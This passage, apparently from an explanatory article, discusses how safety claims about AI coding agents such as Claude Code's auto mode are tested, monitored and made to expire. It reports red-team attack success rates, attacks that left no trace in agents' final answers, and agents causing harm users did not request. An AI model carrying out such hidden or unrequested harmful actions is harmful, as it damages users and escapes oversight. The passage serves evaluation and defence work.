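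Sampling scenarios from real use brings the test closer to what ordinary users do and probably makes it harder to recognize as a test. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But records of ordinary use contain few serious attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The way a team selects the records can also distort the result. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions in either mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

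Monitoring after release can catch attacks that no test included. The methods for detecting a change in the failure rate apply here, but they work only if someone notices the failures. Most of the successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's final answer, so users would not have reported them. Failures may also be noticed too late. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

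Claims about a system should also expire on a set date and whenever the model, its safeguards or its tools change. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on July 17. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of its review mode. Crosley reports that an update to Claude Code in early September narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, so neither the zero nor Rehberger's 60 to 80% applies to the current product. In October, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most of its other apps, but noted that the published data were specific to Claude Code.

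Dziemian and colleagues plan to renew their benchmark every quarter for similar reasons. A claim should also lapse as soon as someone demonstrates an attack it failed to cover, because a new attack can appear before the expiry date. Rehberger published his attack 19 days after Anthropic announced the zero, when a claim set to expire after a quarter would still have been in force.
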